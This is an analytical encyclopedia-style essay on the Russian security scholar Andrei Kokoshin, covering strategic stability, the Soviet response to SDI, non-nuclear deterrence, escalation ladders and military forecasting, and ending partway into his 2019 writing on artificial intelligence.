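# Andrei Kokoshin on artificial intelligence and strategic stability

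## Kokoshin's career and the Soviet study of strategic stability

Andrei Afanasievich Kokoshin, born in Moscow in 1945, is a Russian scholar of international security and a former official who helped set Russia's nuclear policy in the 1990s. He trained as an engineer, became a specialist on American defence policy and advised on Soviet arms control in the 1980s. He then spent six years near the top of the Russian defence establishment, ending as secretary of the Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Since leaving government he has written about nuclear deterrence, deterrence with conventional precision weapons, the forecasting of military technology and, in a short 2019 article, artificial intelligence.

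Few academics who write about deterrence have run a national weapons programme or supervised decisions about the future shape of a country's nuclear forces, as Kokoshin did in July 1998. His writings are therefore fair evidence of how part of the Russian establishment reasons about nuclear war, but weaker evidence of what the Russian government will do, because he has held no executive post since 1998.

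### Career

Kokoshin graduated from the Bauman technical school in Moscow in 1969, specialising in radio-electronic devices. He spent about two decades at the Academy of Sciences' Institute for US and Canadian Studies, where he rose to deputy director. He became known there as one of the leading experts on American defence policy, according to the reference entry *Kokoshin, Andrei Afanasievich*. He was first deputy defence minister from April 1992 to August 1997, then secretary of the Defence Council, then secretary of the Security Council from March to September 1998. From 2000 to 2011 he sat in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. He was dean of Moscow State University's Faculty of World Politics from 2003 to 2019, and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 2006.

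As of July 2025, the staff page *Andrey Kokoshin* at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE University) listed him as the university's deputy academic supervisor and director of its Institute for Advanced Strategic Studies. He has also been a deputy to the president of the Academy since November 2022. He keeps a tie to his old faculty at Lomonosov Moscow State University, and *Issues of Strategic Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Deterrence in Russia's National Security Policy* (Kokoshin, 2024) gives both universities as his affiliations. Profiles that still call him dean, such as Moscow State's *Andrei A. Kokoshin*, are out of date.

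### What strategic stability means

In a first strike, a nuclear power tries to destroy an opponent's weapons before they can be launched. The opponent's retaliation with whatever weapons survive is called a second strike. Deterrence depends on the second strike, because an attacker who expects devastating retaliation gains nothing by attacking.

The American analyst Albert Wohlstetter explained in 1959 why this arrangement is fragile. In *Strategic Stability*, Bogdanov (2022) summarises his argument that fear of a disarming strike pushes a state to attack first, while fear of retaliation holds it back. The economist Thomas Schelling added that the stability of the balance matters more than equality between the two sides. Kokoshin took up this distinction in 2013, using "balance" to refer to the quantities in the nuclear system and "stability" to refer to its quality.

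Two equal forces can be stable or unstable. In a hypothetical unstable case, each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it targets. If the attacker sends two warheads at every silo, each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, chance of surviving. The attack uses 200 warheads from 20 missiles. The attacker still has 800 warheads, while the victim has about four missiles carrying 40. Both governments can calculate this, so each has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

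If every missile instead carries a single warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 missiles at 50 silos destroys about 48 of them and has no missiles left, while the victim has 52. The two sides start out equal in both cases, but in the second the attacker disarms itself by striking first.

Missile defence can upset this. If one side in the ten-warhead missile example had a defence that could stop 40 warheads, it would hardly matter against an intact force of 1,000, but it would stop all 40 that remain after a first strike. So a defence far too weak to protect a country under attack may still protect a country that attacks first from retaliation. American intelligence reasoned this way about Soviet defences in the early 1980s, and Moscow reasoned the same way about American ones, as Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*

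Real arsenals include submarines and mobile launchers, which are much harder to find than silos. A government can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles after satellites and radars detect the attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This saves the silo missiles, but the government must decide within minutes, based on sensor data. A retaliatory strike in the strict Russian sense comes after the warheads have landed.

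Bogdanov writes that Russian military schools define stability in practical terms, as rough equality between the two sides in a first strike, a launch on warning and a retaliatory strike. He finds this definition convenient but incomplete, because it leaves open how much of the retaliatory force survives and whether that is enough to deter, and because it fits poorly in a world with several nuclear powers. Other Russian and American authors extend the term to political relations in general, so that stability means the absence of any ground for serious conflict between nuclear states. Bogdanov seems right to object that this wider usage mostly produces a list of wishes about international relations, with no measures that demonstrably make deterrence more stable.

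The superpowers adopted the narrower idea in a joint statement of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They promised further talks once they had finished START, the treaty they were negotiating on long-range nuclear arms. Future agreements were to "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and settle an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. The two sides would reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and favour systems likely to survive an attack. A separate clause dealt with the risk of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough".

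The statement sets out aims and does not define the term. But Arbatov (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, and Stefanovich (2021), in *30+ Years of Strategic Stability*, both treat the absence of incentives for a first strike as its definition, and most of the later Russian debate starts from that definition.

Scholars dispute whether the two sides really agreed in 1990. Arbatov, a veteran Russian arms-control scholar, thinks they did and that the principle worked. By his figures, the ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles fell from 5:1 to 2:1 over the next three decades, and the share of hard-to-destroy weapons rose from 30–40 percent to 60–70 percent. In the simulated exchanges he cites, neither side can destroy more than half of the other's forces, and the attacker uses up 20 percent more weapons than it hits. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues instead that the START treaty of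 1991 was a victory for Washington's conception of stability over Moscow's, and that the United States used the concept to tip the nuclear balance in its favour.

The 1990 wording partly supports Cameron. It singles out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads, which were Soviet strengths, but does not mention submarine-launched missiles with several warheads. Stefanovich objects to this kind of selectivity because submarine-launched missiles have become so accurate. The two readings are compatible, since a rule can favour one side and still give both less reason to strike first.

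### The asymmetric response to Star Wars

Kokoshin's part in this history begins with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's research programme on partly space-based missile defence, announced on 23 March 1983. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, organised a group of scientists to assess it. Drafts of the group's report circulated in Moscow that year. Velikhov, Kokoshin and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev edited the published version, *Weaponry in Space: The Dilemma of Security* (1986).

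This group is linked with the idea of an asymmetric response, in which the Soviet Union would let the Americans build their missile shield and spend far less on ways of getting through it. The countermeasures that Podvig found in Soviet documents show how this would work. A laser has to heat one patch of a rising missile until the skin fails, so engineers can rotate the missile to spread the heat or cover it with heat-absorbing material. Faster-burning engines shorten the time the missile is exposed. Later in the flight, decoys confuse the defence, and warheads that manoeuvre or glide evade it. One design put eight separate second stages on a single heavy missile, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. Other projects involved interceptors to destroy the satellites on which the shield depended.

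The Soviet measures were cheaper because the Soviet Union was going to replace its missiles in the 1990s anyway and could build the changes into the next generation. Podvig notes that most of the Soviet projects used proven technology. The United States would have had to invent most of its system, put part of it in orbit and make all of it work together on the first try.

Moscow did not choose this course immediately. Velikhov also chaired an official commission, which concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry pressed ahead anyway, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes that broadly mirrored the American one, covering ground- and space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. The Politburo did not ask for coordinated work on countermeasures until October 1986, two days after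 the Reykjavik summit broke down over SDI. The Defence Council received the resulting programmes in July 1987.

The missile countermeasures in those programmes remained contingency plans, for use if arms control failed. Their main effect was political. The Soviet leadership knew it could afford to counter SDI, so it could stop making limits on SDI a condition for cutting offensive weapons. Russia kept developing some of the hardware after the Soviet Union collapsed. One missile project from this effort became the Topol-M, which was first deployed in silos in 1997, Kokoshin's last year at the ministry. Russia tested a gliding warhead from the same project again in 2004.

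The fullest claim for Kokoshin's role in the asymmetric response comes from a 2008 book on its origins by S. K. Oznobishchev, V. Ya. Potapov and V. V. Skokov, subtitled *Velikhov, Kokoshin and Others*. Potapov is hardly a detached source. He later co-wrote a review of one of Kokoshin's books (Veselov, Potapov and Fisenko, 2014, *Political-Military and Scientific-Technical Forecasting*) in a Moscow State University journal, and the reviewers were affiliated with the two universities where Kokoshin worked.

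Podvig's account rests on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Central Committee's defence-industry apparatus, and is independent of Kokoshin's circle. It confirms that Velikhov's group existed and that its reports were well known in both countries. But in this account ministries, weapons designers and the Politburo make the decisions, and Kokoshin appears as co-editor of the 1986 book. The idea was also not unique to the scientists. In December 1985 the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*, reported that two Soviet military writers had just proposed space mines, laser-deflecting coatings and more, better-aimed missiles. Kokoshin helped make the public case for a cheap answer to SDI, but the documents do not show that he designed the one the state adopted.

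### Stability without nuclear weapons

Kokoshin and General Valentin Larionov, a military theorist, applied the same question to tanks and infantry. An army built for rapid offensives creates an incentive to attack first, much as vulnerable missiles do, because whoever waits may lose the forces needed to fight back. In articles published in 1987 and 1988, they looked for a defence that would not alarm neighbouring countries and set out four models.

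In the first variant, each side answers an attack with an immediate counter-offensive, and its preparations are hard for the other side to distinguish from preparations for an invasion. The second follows the battle of Kursk in 1943, with the defender absorbing the attack from prepared positions and then launching a general offensive. In the third, the defender drives the invader out but stops at the border. In the fourth, neither side has the means for a large offensive. The closer the two sides move to the fourth variant, the less either gains by striking first. But tanks, aircraft and mobile reserves serve defence as well as attack, so a government can adopt a defensive doctrine and still be able to invade.

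### The laboratory of artificial intelligence

Kokoshin's connection with artificial intelligence also goes back to the 1980s, according to an article by Vladimir Zolotarev and V. Potapov in a Russian military weekly in October 2020, days before Kokoshin's 75th birthday. They write that as deputy director of the institute he supervised a laboratory of artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling, which Velikhov had decided to create. By their account, the laboratory built computer models of strategic stability and soon passed them to the General Staff of the Soviet armed forces. Zolotarev, a retired major general, is a researcher at the faculty that Kokoshin led for 16 years, according to the author's note to Zolotarev's *War Through an Interdisciplinary Lens*, an admiring review of another Kokoshin book. The account may well be true, since the institute was a natural place for such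 work and the General Staff a natural user of it. But it comes from friends, and Podvig, who describes the military's own studies of SDI, mentions neither the laboratory nor its models.

How the models worked is even harder to establish. Bogdanov credits mathematicians in the field as a whole with models of how the military balance changes over time and statistical studies of massive nuclear exchanges under varying assumptions. Such statistical studies extend the silo arithmetic above to thousands of weapons of different types and account for chance. If the laboratory followed the usual practice, its models were similar, but this is a guess.

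One Soviet project from the same years shows what artificial intelligence could add. In *Interdependence in a Crisis Situation*, Sergeev, Akimov and colleagues modelled the Cuban missile crisis. They published the longer version in the institute's journal in 1989, but nothing in the paper ties it to Kokoshin's laboratory. They took 34 Soviet and American actions between July 1962 and January 1963 and treated each as a choice between cooperation and conflict. Game theory normally uses players' preferences to predict their actions, but Sergeev and colleagues used the actions to infer the preferences that best explained them. Each side can rank the four possible outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 possible games. Up to 22 October, the day of President Kennedy's television address on the crisis, more than 160 of these games fitted the record equally well. By 7 January 1963, only the game of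 Chicken had any substantial likelihood. In Chicken, each player most wants the other to back down and most fears that neither will.

The second half of the project drew on the artificial intelligence of the time, in which researchers wrote knowledge into a program by hand and the program learned nothing from data. The team used Kennedy's speeches and press statements to map the factors he seemed to have in mind, with positive or negative links between them. The program then switched factors on and off and traced the effect on American goals. When it switched on Soviet "sincerity" and "restraint", the measures Kennedy had already announced achieved 98 percent of those goals, and further escalation became unnecessary.

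That percentage describes only the map, which is based on a handful of public texts by one man who was choosing his words for an audience. The exchange models have the opposite weakness, since they use inputs that engineers can estimate, such as accuracy and silo hardness, but leave out what a frightened leader believes. Bogdanov says the mathematical work stalled for much the same reason: too many different kinds of factors affect the outcome, some in ways that are far from obvious.

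## Nuclear deterrence, non-nuclear deterrence and escalation, 1992 to 2024

### The decisions of July 1998

In the 1990s Russia could barely afford the arsenal it had inherited. Defence budgets kept shrinking, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had separated many weapons plants from their suppliers. Kokoshin writes in his 2024 article on deterrence that the Defence Ministry and the arms industry nevertheless preserved the country's two main nuclear weapons centres and the two networks of designers and factories that build its land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

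In July 1998 the Security Council, with Kokoshin as its secretary, decided to keep funding Russia's nuclear triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that an attacker would have to defeat three different kinds of force at once. It also decided to keep the country's shorter-range nuclear weapons, improve the weapons complex and develop the early-warning system.

In his 2013 book, *Political-Military and Military-Strategic Problems of Russia's National Security and International Security*, Kokoshin wrote that Russia relied on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces and economy were weak. In his short account of the Council's 1998 decisions, which he helped prepare, he mentions no opponents or rejected options, so the account doesn't show how close the choice was.

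### How much of the force gets through

Kokoshin judges whether a nuclear force is large enough using three parameters from the Soviet and Russian weapons scientist Yuri Trutnev: total explosive yield, which must be enough to cause unacceptable damage; the share of the retaliatory force that survives the enemy's first strike; and the share of that surviving force that penetrates the enemy's missile, space and air defences.

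The two shares multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,500 warheads, 20 percent survive a first strike and 80 percent of the survivors penetrate the defences. Then 300 survive and 240 arrive. If the country instead launches on warning and gets 90 percent of its warheads away before the attack lands, 1,350 take off and 1,080 arrive.

Kokoshin uses this difference to measure what early warning contributes, a rule he takes from a Russian reference work on missile and space defence. Here it is 840 warheads, more than three-quarters of the larger strike. An enemy who blinded the early-warning system could therefore cut the expected response from 1,080 warheads to 240 without destroying any missiles. In *Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Past and Present* (2011), Kokoshin listed the disabling of early-warning systems, along with missile defence, among the threats to stability.

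Early warning adds less as the force becomes harder to destroy. If 60 percent of the warheads survived, 720 would arrive after a first strike and early warning would add only 360. Kokoshin says concealed mobile launchers, stronger silos and quieter submarines have already made a disarming strike on Russia senseless. If he is right, Russia has less need to launch on warning than the first set of figures suggests. He still wants Russia to have the option, because the threat of it also deters an attacker who hopes to kill the leadership before it can give orders.

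That option makes a false alarm dangerous. The extra 840 warheads are available only if leaders act before the first explosion confirms the attack. If the sensors are wrong, the country has started a nuclear war, and its opponent will probably fire back. In the 2013 book Kokoshin lists four sources of accidental nuclear war:

- technical errors in early-warning and weapons-control systems
- badly organised flows of information to the people who decide
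- misreading of the data
- mechanical mistakes or breakdowns by people who are tired or ill

He considers a combination of these the most dangerous case. He also warns of "strategic resonance", in which unintended actions on both sides reinforce each other. In the book's preface, General Yuri Baluevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and two other retired generals highlight a related point from Kokoshin's study of the Cuban missile crisis. High alert makes accidental or unauthorised use more likely, while the safeguards against it work best when tension is low. Governments are therefore most likely to depend on early warning when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

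Kokoshin's remedies are constant checks on equipment, procedures and staff, and regular exercises for the president and whoever would take over the decision. In 2024 he also wanted the early-warning system to guarantee reliable information under any conditions, which no sensor network can do. The missile defence around Moscow is a more practical help, and he values it partly because it could stop a limited strike and give the leadership more time to decide.

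Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, report that American planners in the Cold War set the threshold of unacceptable damage at 400 warheads on the Soviet homeland and later lowered it to 200. They describe Russian definitions as roughly similar. The 240 arriving warheads in the example would be enough under the later threshold but not the earlier one.

Kokoshin agrees with specialists who say that unacceptable damage has no scientific measure. He prefers the wording in Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine, a "prescribed" level of damage, and would count the medical and climatic after-effects of nuclear explosions as part of that damage. Planners can prescribe any level, but whether it deters depends on what the other side's leaders fear, which Kokoshin concedes is very hard to identify.

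### A warning before nuclear use

A government that can respond to a limited attack only by starting a nuclear war may not respond at all, and its opponent may count on that. Kokoshin called the opponent's advantage escalation dominance, the ability to raise the level of violence beyond what the other side can match. He proposed using long-range precision weapons with conventional warheads to deny an opponent this advantage.

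In the early 1980s General Vitaly Shabanov, the Soviet deputy defence minister for armaments, pointed out that conventional weapons were becoming so accurate and powerful that their effects approached those of low-yield nuclear weapons. A warhead that lands within a few metres of a bridge or command post can destroy it without a nuclear explosion. In the 1990s Kokoshin and colleagues in the ministry and the two councils worked on how to use such weapons for deterrence, while the arms industry developed them.

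One was the Kh-555, a rebuilt version of an older air-launched cruise missile, and another was the longer-range Kh-101. GLONASS, the Russian satellite navigation system, was also essential to the effort because long-range missiles need position data to navigate. Its basic constellation was complete by 1995.

Kokoshin published the idea in 2003 as "pre-nuclear deterrence". In 2009, in proposals for a new Military Doctrine written with V. Ya. Potapov and A. G. Savelyev, he specified when Russia would use it in a war. Russia would threaten precision strikes as a last warning before selectively using fairly low-yield nuclear weapons. The targets would include valuable sites well away from the forces attacking Russia. Kokoshin judges their value more by their importance to the enemy's security and war effort than by their price.

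The 2014 Military Doctrine adopted the term non-nuclear deterrence, but defined it loosely as a set of diplomatic, military and technical measures to prevent aggression by non-nuclear means. That definition does not include a last warning, so the doctrine is stronger evidence that the state had accepted Kokoshin's general idea than that it had adopted his plan. Other Russian specialists went further than a warning during a war. V. M. Burenok and O. B. Achasov wrote in 2007 that non-nuclear deterrence includes showing a readiness to strike pre-emptively.

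Kokoshin thinks non-nuclear deterrence is in many ways much harder to arrange than nuclear deterrence. The damage is smaller, so the choice of target matters more. The strike also has to carry a political message, and planners have to work through many political, strategic and even tactical scenarios in advance, using careful computer modelling. Precision weapons depend even more than nuclear ones on reconnaissance, targeting and navigation, much of which uses equipment that also serves civilian purposes.

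Besides being hard to arrange, the warning strike is risky because some launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and a radar operator cannot see which kind is on the way. The enemy may decide how to respond before it learns that the strike was only a warning.

### The test of Ukraine

Kokoshin writes that Russia convincingly demonstrated its long-range precision weapons in Syria and Ukraine. Russia showed that it could use them in combat, but the war in Ukraine gives less support to the idea that they deter. When his article appeared in December 2024, nearly three years of missile strikes had not made Ukraine give up. A reviewer in the Naval Review argues that Russia's earlier attempts to coerce Ukraine and NATO failed because neither found the threats credible.

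The comparison is imperfect, because Kokoshin's last warning is meant for a coalition attacking Russia, whose members might have less at stake than Ukraine. The warning would also come with an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons next. Still, the war shows that a country can absorb many conventional strikes without drawing the conclusion the attacker wants.

According to Kaushal and Dolzikova, whose study the US European Command funded, Russian planners had hoped to make an opponent back down in a regional war by inflicting damage in measured doses, including with nuclear weapons. They argue that the performance of Western air defences in Ukraine has probably increased the planners' doubts that this would work.

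Missile defence makes it harder to keep a warning strike small. To land five missiles against a defence that stops 20 percent of incoming missiles, an attacker must fire six or seven. Against a defence that stops 80 percent, it must fire 25. A salvo of 25 missiles that might be nuclear no longer looks like a warning, and if the defence performs badly, the damage will be far greater than intended.

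The two researchers also argue that gradual escalation works best for a country that is sure it can still retaliate after a first strike. Otherwise any limited step, such as fitting a few warheads to its missiles, may prompt the opponent to destroy the whole arsenal. They think Russian fears of a first strike have grown since 2017. The last warning therefore depends on Trutnev's survival share, because a government that expects to lose most of its warheads cannot safely begin with a limited step.

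They infer part of what Russian planners have probably learned from the war by comparing pre-war assumptions with what happened, because direct evidence is scarce. They also think Russia could recover some of its flexibility with new missiles such as the Oreshnik and better air defences. Their argument weakens Kokoshin's case for measured strikes but does not refute it, and is consistent with his own judgement that such strikes are hard to arrange.

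### Seventeen steps from crisis to nuclear war

Kokoshin described how wars escalate in *The Problems of the Applied Theory of War* (2018), a book that the NATO Defense College considered important for understanding how Russian leaders think about war. He adapted the American strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, reducing its 44 rungs to ten.

In 2021 he expanded the ladder to 17 rungs in a short book with three retired generals: Baluevsky; Viktor Esin, a former senior commander of the missile forces; and Alexander Shlyakhturov, a former head of military intelligence. Clint Reach (2022) translates the whole ladder in a review that shares the book's title, *Escalation and Deescalation of Crises, Armed Conflicts, and Wars*.

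| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information operations and economic sanctions |
| 2 | Threats to use force |
| 3 | Political crisis with shows of force, but no combat |
| 4 | Hybrid war: special forces, proxies and private military companies, with political and economic pressure |
| 5 | A deadly incident between great powers, deliberate or not |
| 6 | Local conventional war, with cyberattacks only on the conventional forces involved |
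| 7 | Regional war on land, at sea and in the air, with wider cyberattacks |
| 8 | Attacks on satellites, except those that warn of a missile attack |
| 9 | Large conventional war that spares big cities, chemical plants and nuclear power stations |
| 10 | Cyberattacks on government and vital civilian infrastructure |
| 11 | Disruption of big cities, destruction of chemical plants and nuclear power stations |
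| 12 | Nuclear threats as direct political and military pressure |
| 13 | Sinking of a ballistic-missile submarine by conventional means, deliberate or not |
| 14 | Demonstration nuclear explosion in an empty area |
| 15 | Limited nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 16 | Strategic nuclear strikes on the enemy's forces, with an attempt to spare civilians |
| 17 | Massive nuclear strikes, including on large cities |

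A conflict need not move up the ladder one rung at a time. The authors say a nuclear crisis can break out abruptly, without a local or regional war first. They also doubt that great powers could keep a regional war at rung 7, since neither side would want to admit defeat and both would move towards the nuclear threshold.

Attacking early-warning systems is one of the more important thresholds on the ladder. Cyberattacks in a local war do not target these systems, and the attacks on satellites at rung 8 exclude those that detect missiles. The worked example shows that blinding those satellites would look like preparation for a first strike. But none of the higher rungs specifies when attacks on them would begin, an odd omission given how much depends on them.

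The boundaries between other rungs are unclear. The authors are willing to equate destroying a nuclear power station with using weapons of mass destruction because it could kill so many people, although it comes before any nuclear explosion on the ladder. They add that many experts think it is impossible to tell a cyberattack on shorter-range nuclear weapons from one on conventional weapons that use the same launchers. A side that meant to stay at rung 6 might therefore seem to its opponent to be disabling nuclear forces.

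The conventional last warning has no rung of its own, but it would presumably come between rungs 9 and 14, alongside other precision-missile attacks. The enemy would have to recognise it as a warning in the middle of a bombardment, which again suggests that Kokoshin is right about the difficulty.

The book also leaves a tension in his position. Rungs 14 to 16 describe limited nuclear use, yet the authors seriously doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited, and they cite many experts who expect the first use to lead inevitably to a massive exchange. If so, following a last warning with "selective" nuclear strikes would be close to suicide. One can defend the idea by arguing that the danger of losing control frightens the opponent, but such a threat works only as long as nobody has to carry it out.

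Reach reports that the authors, like the Russian government, deny that Russia has a doctrine of using nuclear weapons early to force an end to a war. He considers much of this dispute semantic, since Russian doctrine permits nuclear use in response to a conventional attack. He thinks Russian planners probably have in mind a desperate situation, in which Russia is losing on its borders and the survival of the state is in doubt.

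Because several small events could coincide and produce a war that neither side wants, the book's authors recommend constant contact between professional soldiers at various levels, starting with the Russian chief of the General Staff and the American chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such contacts cannot settle a real conflict of interests, but they can help with the accidents and ambiguous attacks that appear throughout the escalation ladder.

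In 2024 Kokoshin added that Russia's defence plans should include escalation control and measured demonstrations of force. He called these demonstrations "strategic gestures", a phrase from the Soviet military theorist Alexander Svechin. They include missile tests, bomber flights and submarine patrols in waters where submarines are hard to find. Governments should base their design on how the opponent's leaders think and decide. The book's escalation ladder, however, places shows of force on rung 3, so a gesture meant to deter also escalates.

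### More than two nuclear powers

Kokoshin wants planners to judge every such gesture by its effect on stability at two levels, system-wide (among the nuclear powers as a whole) and regional. He does not develop the distinction in the 2024 article, but it is useful because a missile deployment meant to deter a neighbour can alarm a distant power whose territory is also within range.

China is the main reason the system-wide level has become harder to assess. It has added nuclear-armed submarines to its land-based missiles and is close to having a modern bomber force. Kokoshin cites estimates that its strategic forces could reach the present Russian and American level before 2030. He expects a radically different military situation, with consequences for stability that nobody can yet predict well.

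Equality cannot work as a rule among three rivals if each insists on matching the other two combined. If the first has as many warheads as the second and third together, the second can match the first and third together only if the third has none. Survivability is easier to achieve, because all three could in principle have forces able to retaliate after an attack. An attacker that uses most of its warheads on one rival would also have fewer left to deter the other. But a cautious planner will assume that the other two might act together, and will want more weapons for that case. Luchina describes relations among Russia, China and the United States as a "Great Strategic Triangle", with an accelerating arms race that may be extremely difficult to stop.

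The regional and system-wide levels also affect each other. According to Kaushal and Dolzikova, the limited evidence suggests that Russia does not entirely welcome China's build-up. One possible reason is that it gives the United States an incentive to put medium-range missiles in the Pacific, which Russia regards as a threat.

Russian specialists disagree about whether the old concept of strategic stability can describe this world. Karaganov and Suslov call it obsolete. Trenin wants a new definition that covers any pair of nuclear states, including pairs involving India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Savelyev takes the opposite view in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense* (2023), although he co-wrote the 2009 proposals with Kokoshin. He thinks the concept fits only Russia and the United States and that extending it mostly causes confusion.

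Savelyev thinks deterrence can work between almost any nuclear states, but that stability in the strict sense requires two rivals of roughly equal strength, each able to retaliate after a surprise attack. A weak nuclear state cannot count on being able to retaliate against a strong one, but it may still deter it, because the stronger side has to consider the political, legal and other consequences of striking first. He calls this "self-deterrence" and suggests, though he admits he has no direct proof, that it helped keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and the Soviet Union from using them in Afghanistan.

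Politics is also an obstacle. To base their relations on strategic stability, Russia and China would have to admit that they could imagine exchanging nuclear strikes, which Savelyev thinks neither would do. The United States would have to accept China as an equal, and China would have to accept that others might see it as a potential nuclear aggressor. Among the remaining nuclear states, he can imagine the concept applying only to India and Pakistan, and only in theory.

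Savelyev makes a good case that the 1990 formula, which aimed to remove the incentives for a first strike, would be hard to turn into a treaty among three powers. But incentives to strike first do not depend on whether governments admit to them. He also concedes that if China reached the Russian and American level, calculations for each pair could show a stable balance. Kokoshin can therefore still use the concept as a tool of analysis, even where no government would sign a statement based on it.

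Savelyev's other objection is to the calculations on which Kokoshin relies. He calls the standard scenario, a massive surprise attack, "absolutely far-fetched". The victim would notice the preparations, disperse its bombers and send its submarines to sea. In the worked example, that could raise the surviving share from 20 percent to 60 percent or more, removing much of the case for launching on warning. He also argues that missile defence is less destabilising than the usual theory holds, because no attacker could trust it to stop every warhead aimed at its capital.

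This is a fair criticism of planning for a surprise attack in peacetime. It is less reassuring about a crisis already under way, because bombers dispersing and submarines leaving port can look to the other side like preparations for an attack. Savelyev also says his argument holds only if the leaders of the great nuclear powers are reasonable and will not make suicidal decisions. Kokoshin's list of accidents shows how reasonable leaders might still make such a decision if they had bad information and only minutes to act.

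## Military forecasting, cyber conflict and artificial intelligence, 2008 to 2026

### What can be forecast

Missiles and submarines stay in service for decades, so anyone who orders them has to guess what an opponent will be able to do long afterwards. Kokoshin faced this problem in office. According to Veselov and colleagues, two of whom had worked for the Security Council, he relied on medium- and long-term forecasts when he decided to develop the Topol-M and Yars missiles and the Borei submarines. He later wrote about the theory in a short book on systems thinking in world politics (second edition, 2008) and a 2014 book on forecasting for national security.

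The 2014 book distinguishes uncertainty from unpredictability. Uncertainty comes from weak methods and poor data, so improving them reduces it. Unpredictability arises because people can act on a forecast. Suppose analysts warn that a rival will be able to disable a satellite network within ten years, and the government responds by building spares. The attack may never come, and the warning will look wrong even though it was useful. Kokoshin thinks this makes forecasting more valuable, because governments can use it to change events. Forecasters are also hard to judge, since one whose forecast fails can always say that it prevented the disaster.

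Kokoshin's basic method is to identify a trend and project it forward, linearly or otherwise. He adds historical analogies, which he says experienced analysts use partly by intuition, and he cares more about the quality of the experts than their number. He distrusts heavy mathematics because, in his view, decades of mathematical research on world politics in the United States added little knowledge, and almost nobody foresaw the financial crisis of 2008. He cites two Princeton scholars, Klaus Knorr and Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed in 1968 that such work be called "conjecture", a humbler name. Kokoshin keeps the word "forecasting" but agrees that leaders should not expect precise results. Veselov and colleagues regret that he does not discuss how leaders treat the forecasts they receive, which is a fair complaint because few scholars were better placed to describe this.

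Kokoshin's model forecaster is Friedrich Engels. In his 2018 book on the theory of war, Kokoshin recounts how Engels predicted in December 1887 a world war with eight to ten million soldiers, the devastation of the Thirty Years' War compressed into three or four years, and crowns rolling in the street by the dozen. A few weeks later Engels added that the war would not end quickly. Kokoshin attributes Engels's foresight to his close study of European politics and weapons after the Franco-Prussian War, and says the predictions failed where ideology shaped them most.

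The passages Kokoshin quotes describe the scale and consequences of the war but do not give its date, which is probably as much as trend analysis can offer. They are weak evidence for the method because Kokoshin chose them knowing what had happened, and he admits that successful forecasts of this kind are extremely rare.

His 2014 forecast about China is a better test. He thought it highly probable that China would move beyond "minimum deterrence" and at some point deploy more launchers and warheads, especially if it saw American missile defence as a threat to its ability to retaliate. He also expected a new intercontinental bomber. Ten years later the build-up was well under way, though China had not yet unveiled the bomber. He got the direction right, but he gave the timing only as "the medium term or later", which almost any later date would satisfy.

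In *On Some Methodological Issues of the Study of Wars*, Kokoshin (2020) explains why so many military forecasts fail. He blames Russian military scholars for studying operations apart from politics, economics and sociology, a habit that the Soviet theorist Alexei Toporkov called "abstract rationalism" in 1927. The state made matters worse in the 1930s by persecuting some of the best forecasters, including Svechin, and withdrawing their books. Secrecy then kept civilian scholars away from military subjects. Kokoshin wants mixed teams of soldiers and social scientists to study war, including its technology, because technology's effect on war depends on the society that uses it and its own dynamics remain poorly understood.

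### The next revolution in military affairs

Kokoshin published a book on revolutions in military affairs in 2005 and returned to the subject in 2014. He expected the next revolution to come largely from military robots, from equipment and soldiers that are harder to detect, and from breakthroughs in fighting through computer networks. He based his forecast for robots on a trend in American forces, which had one robot for every 50 soldiers in Iraq and one for every 30 in Afghanistan. By 2010 the United States reportedly owned 12,000 ground robots and more than 8,000 flying ones. He treated artificial intelligence mainly as a way to make such machines more autonomous. He also told forecasters to consider the legal and humanitarian side of using robots against people.

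His advice on procurement is more original. He wanted Russia to develop reconnaissance, targeting, communications and command systems before the aircraft, ships and tanks that would use them. This reverses the usual order because precision weapons depend on information networks.

He also observed that civilian technology had been advancing faster than military technology in many fields for more than two decades. China had already responded to this trend by merging its separate defence-industry authority into the industry ministry, but he thought Russian officials underrated it. He expected microelectronics to remain the most important technology for the foreseeable future, and concluded that Russia's arms industry could modernise only if civilian high-technology industry grew on a large scale.

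The 2018 book has a chapter of about 60 pages on the "military technosphere", roughly all weapons and military equipment, and how it changes war. According to Zolotarev, one of its themes is how new technology could reduce civilian deaths. Zolotarev also reports that Kokoshin counted weapons using artificial intelligence among the main military trends of the time.

### How Kokoshin describes artificial intelligence

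Kokoshin's three-page 2019 article on AI and Russian security appeared among the papers of a session of the Academy of Sciences. He writes that AI is in a "third wave". By his account, research began in the 1950s and has risen and fallen several times since, including in security work. The current wave has brought very high optimism, which he links to the spread of information technology and the mathematics behind it. If his friends' account of the Soviet AI laboratory is right, he saw an earlier wave up close.

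Kokoshin takes his definitions of AI from two fellow academicians. Igor Sokolov describes it as a science that combines mathematics, computing, linguistics and the study of cognition. People use its methods when they have no exact tool or ready-made procedure for a problem, or when the available procedure takes too long. Konstantin Rudakov adds that AI does not need an adequate mathematical model of its subject, which is why it has so many applications.

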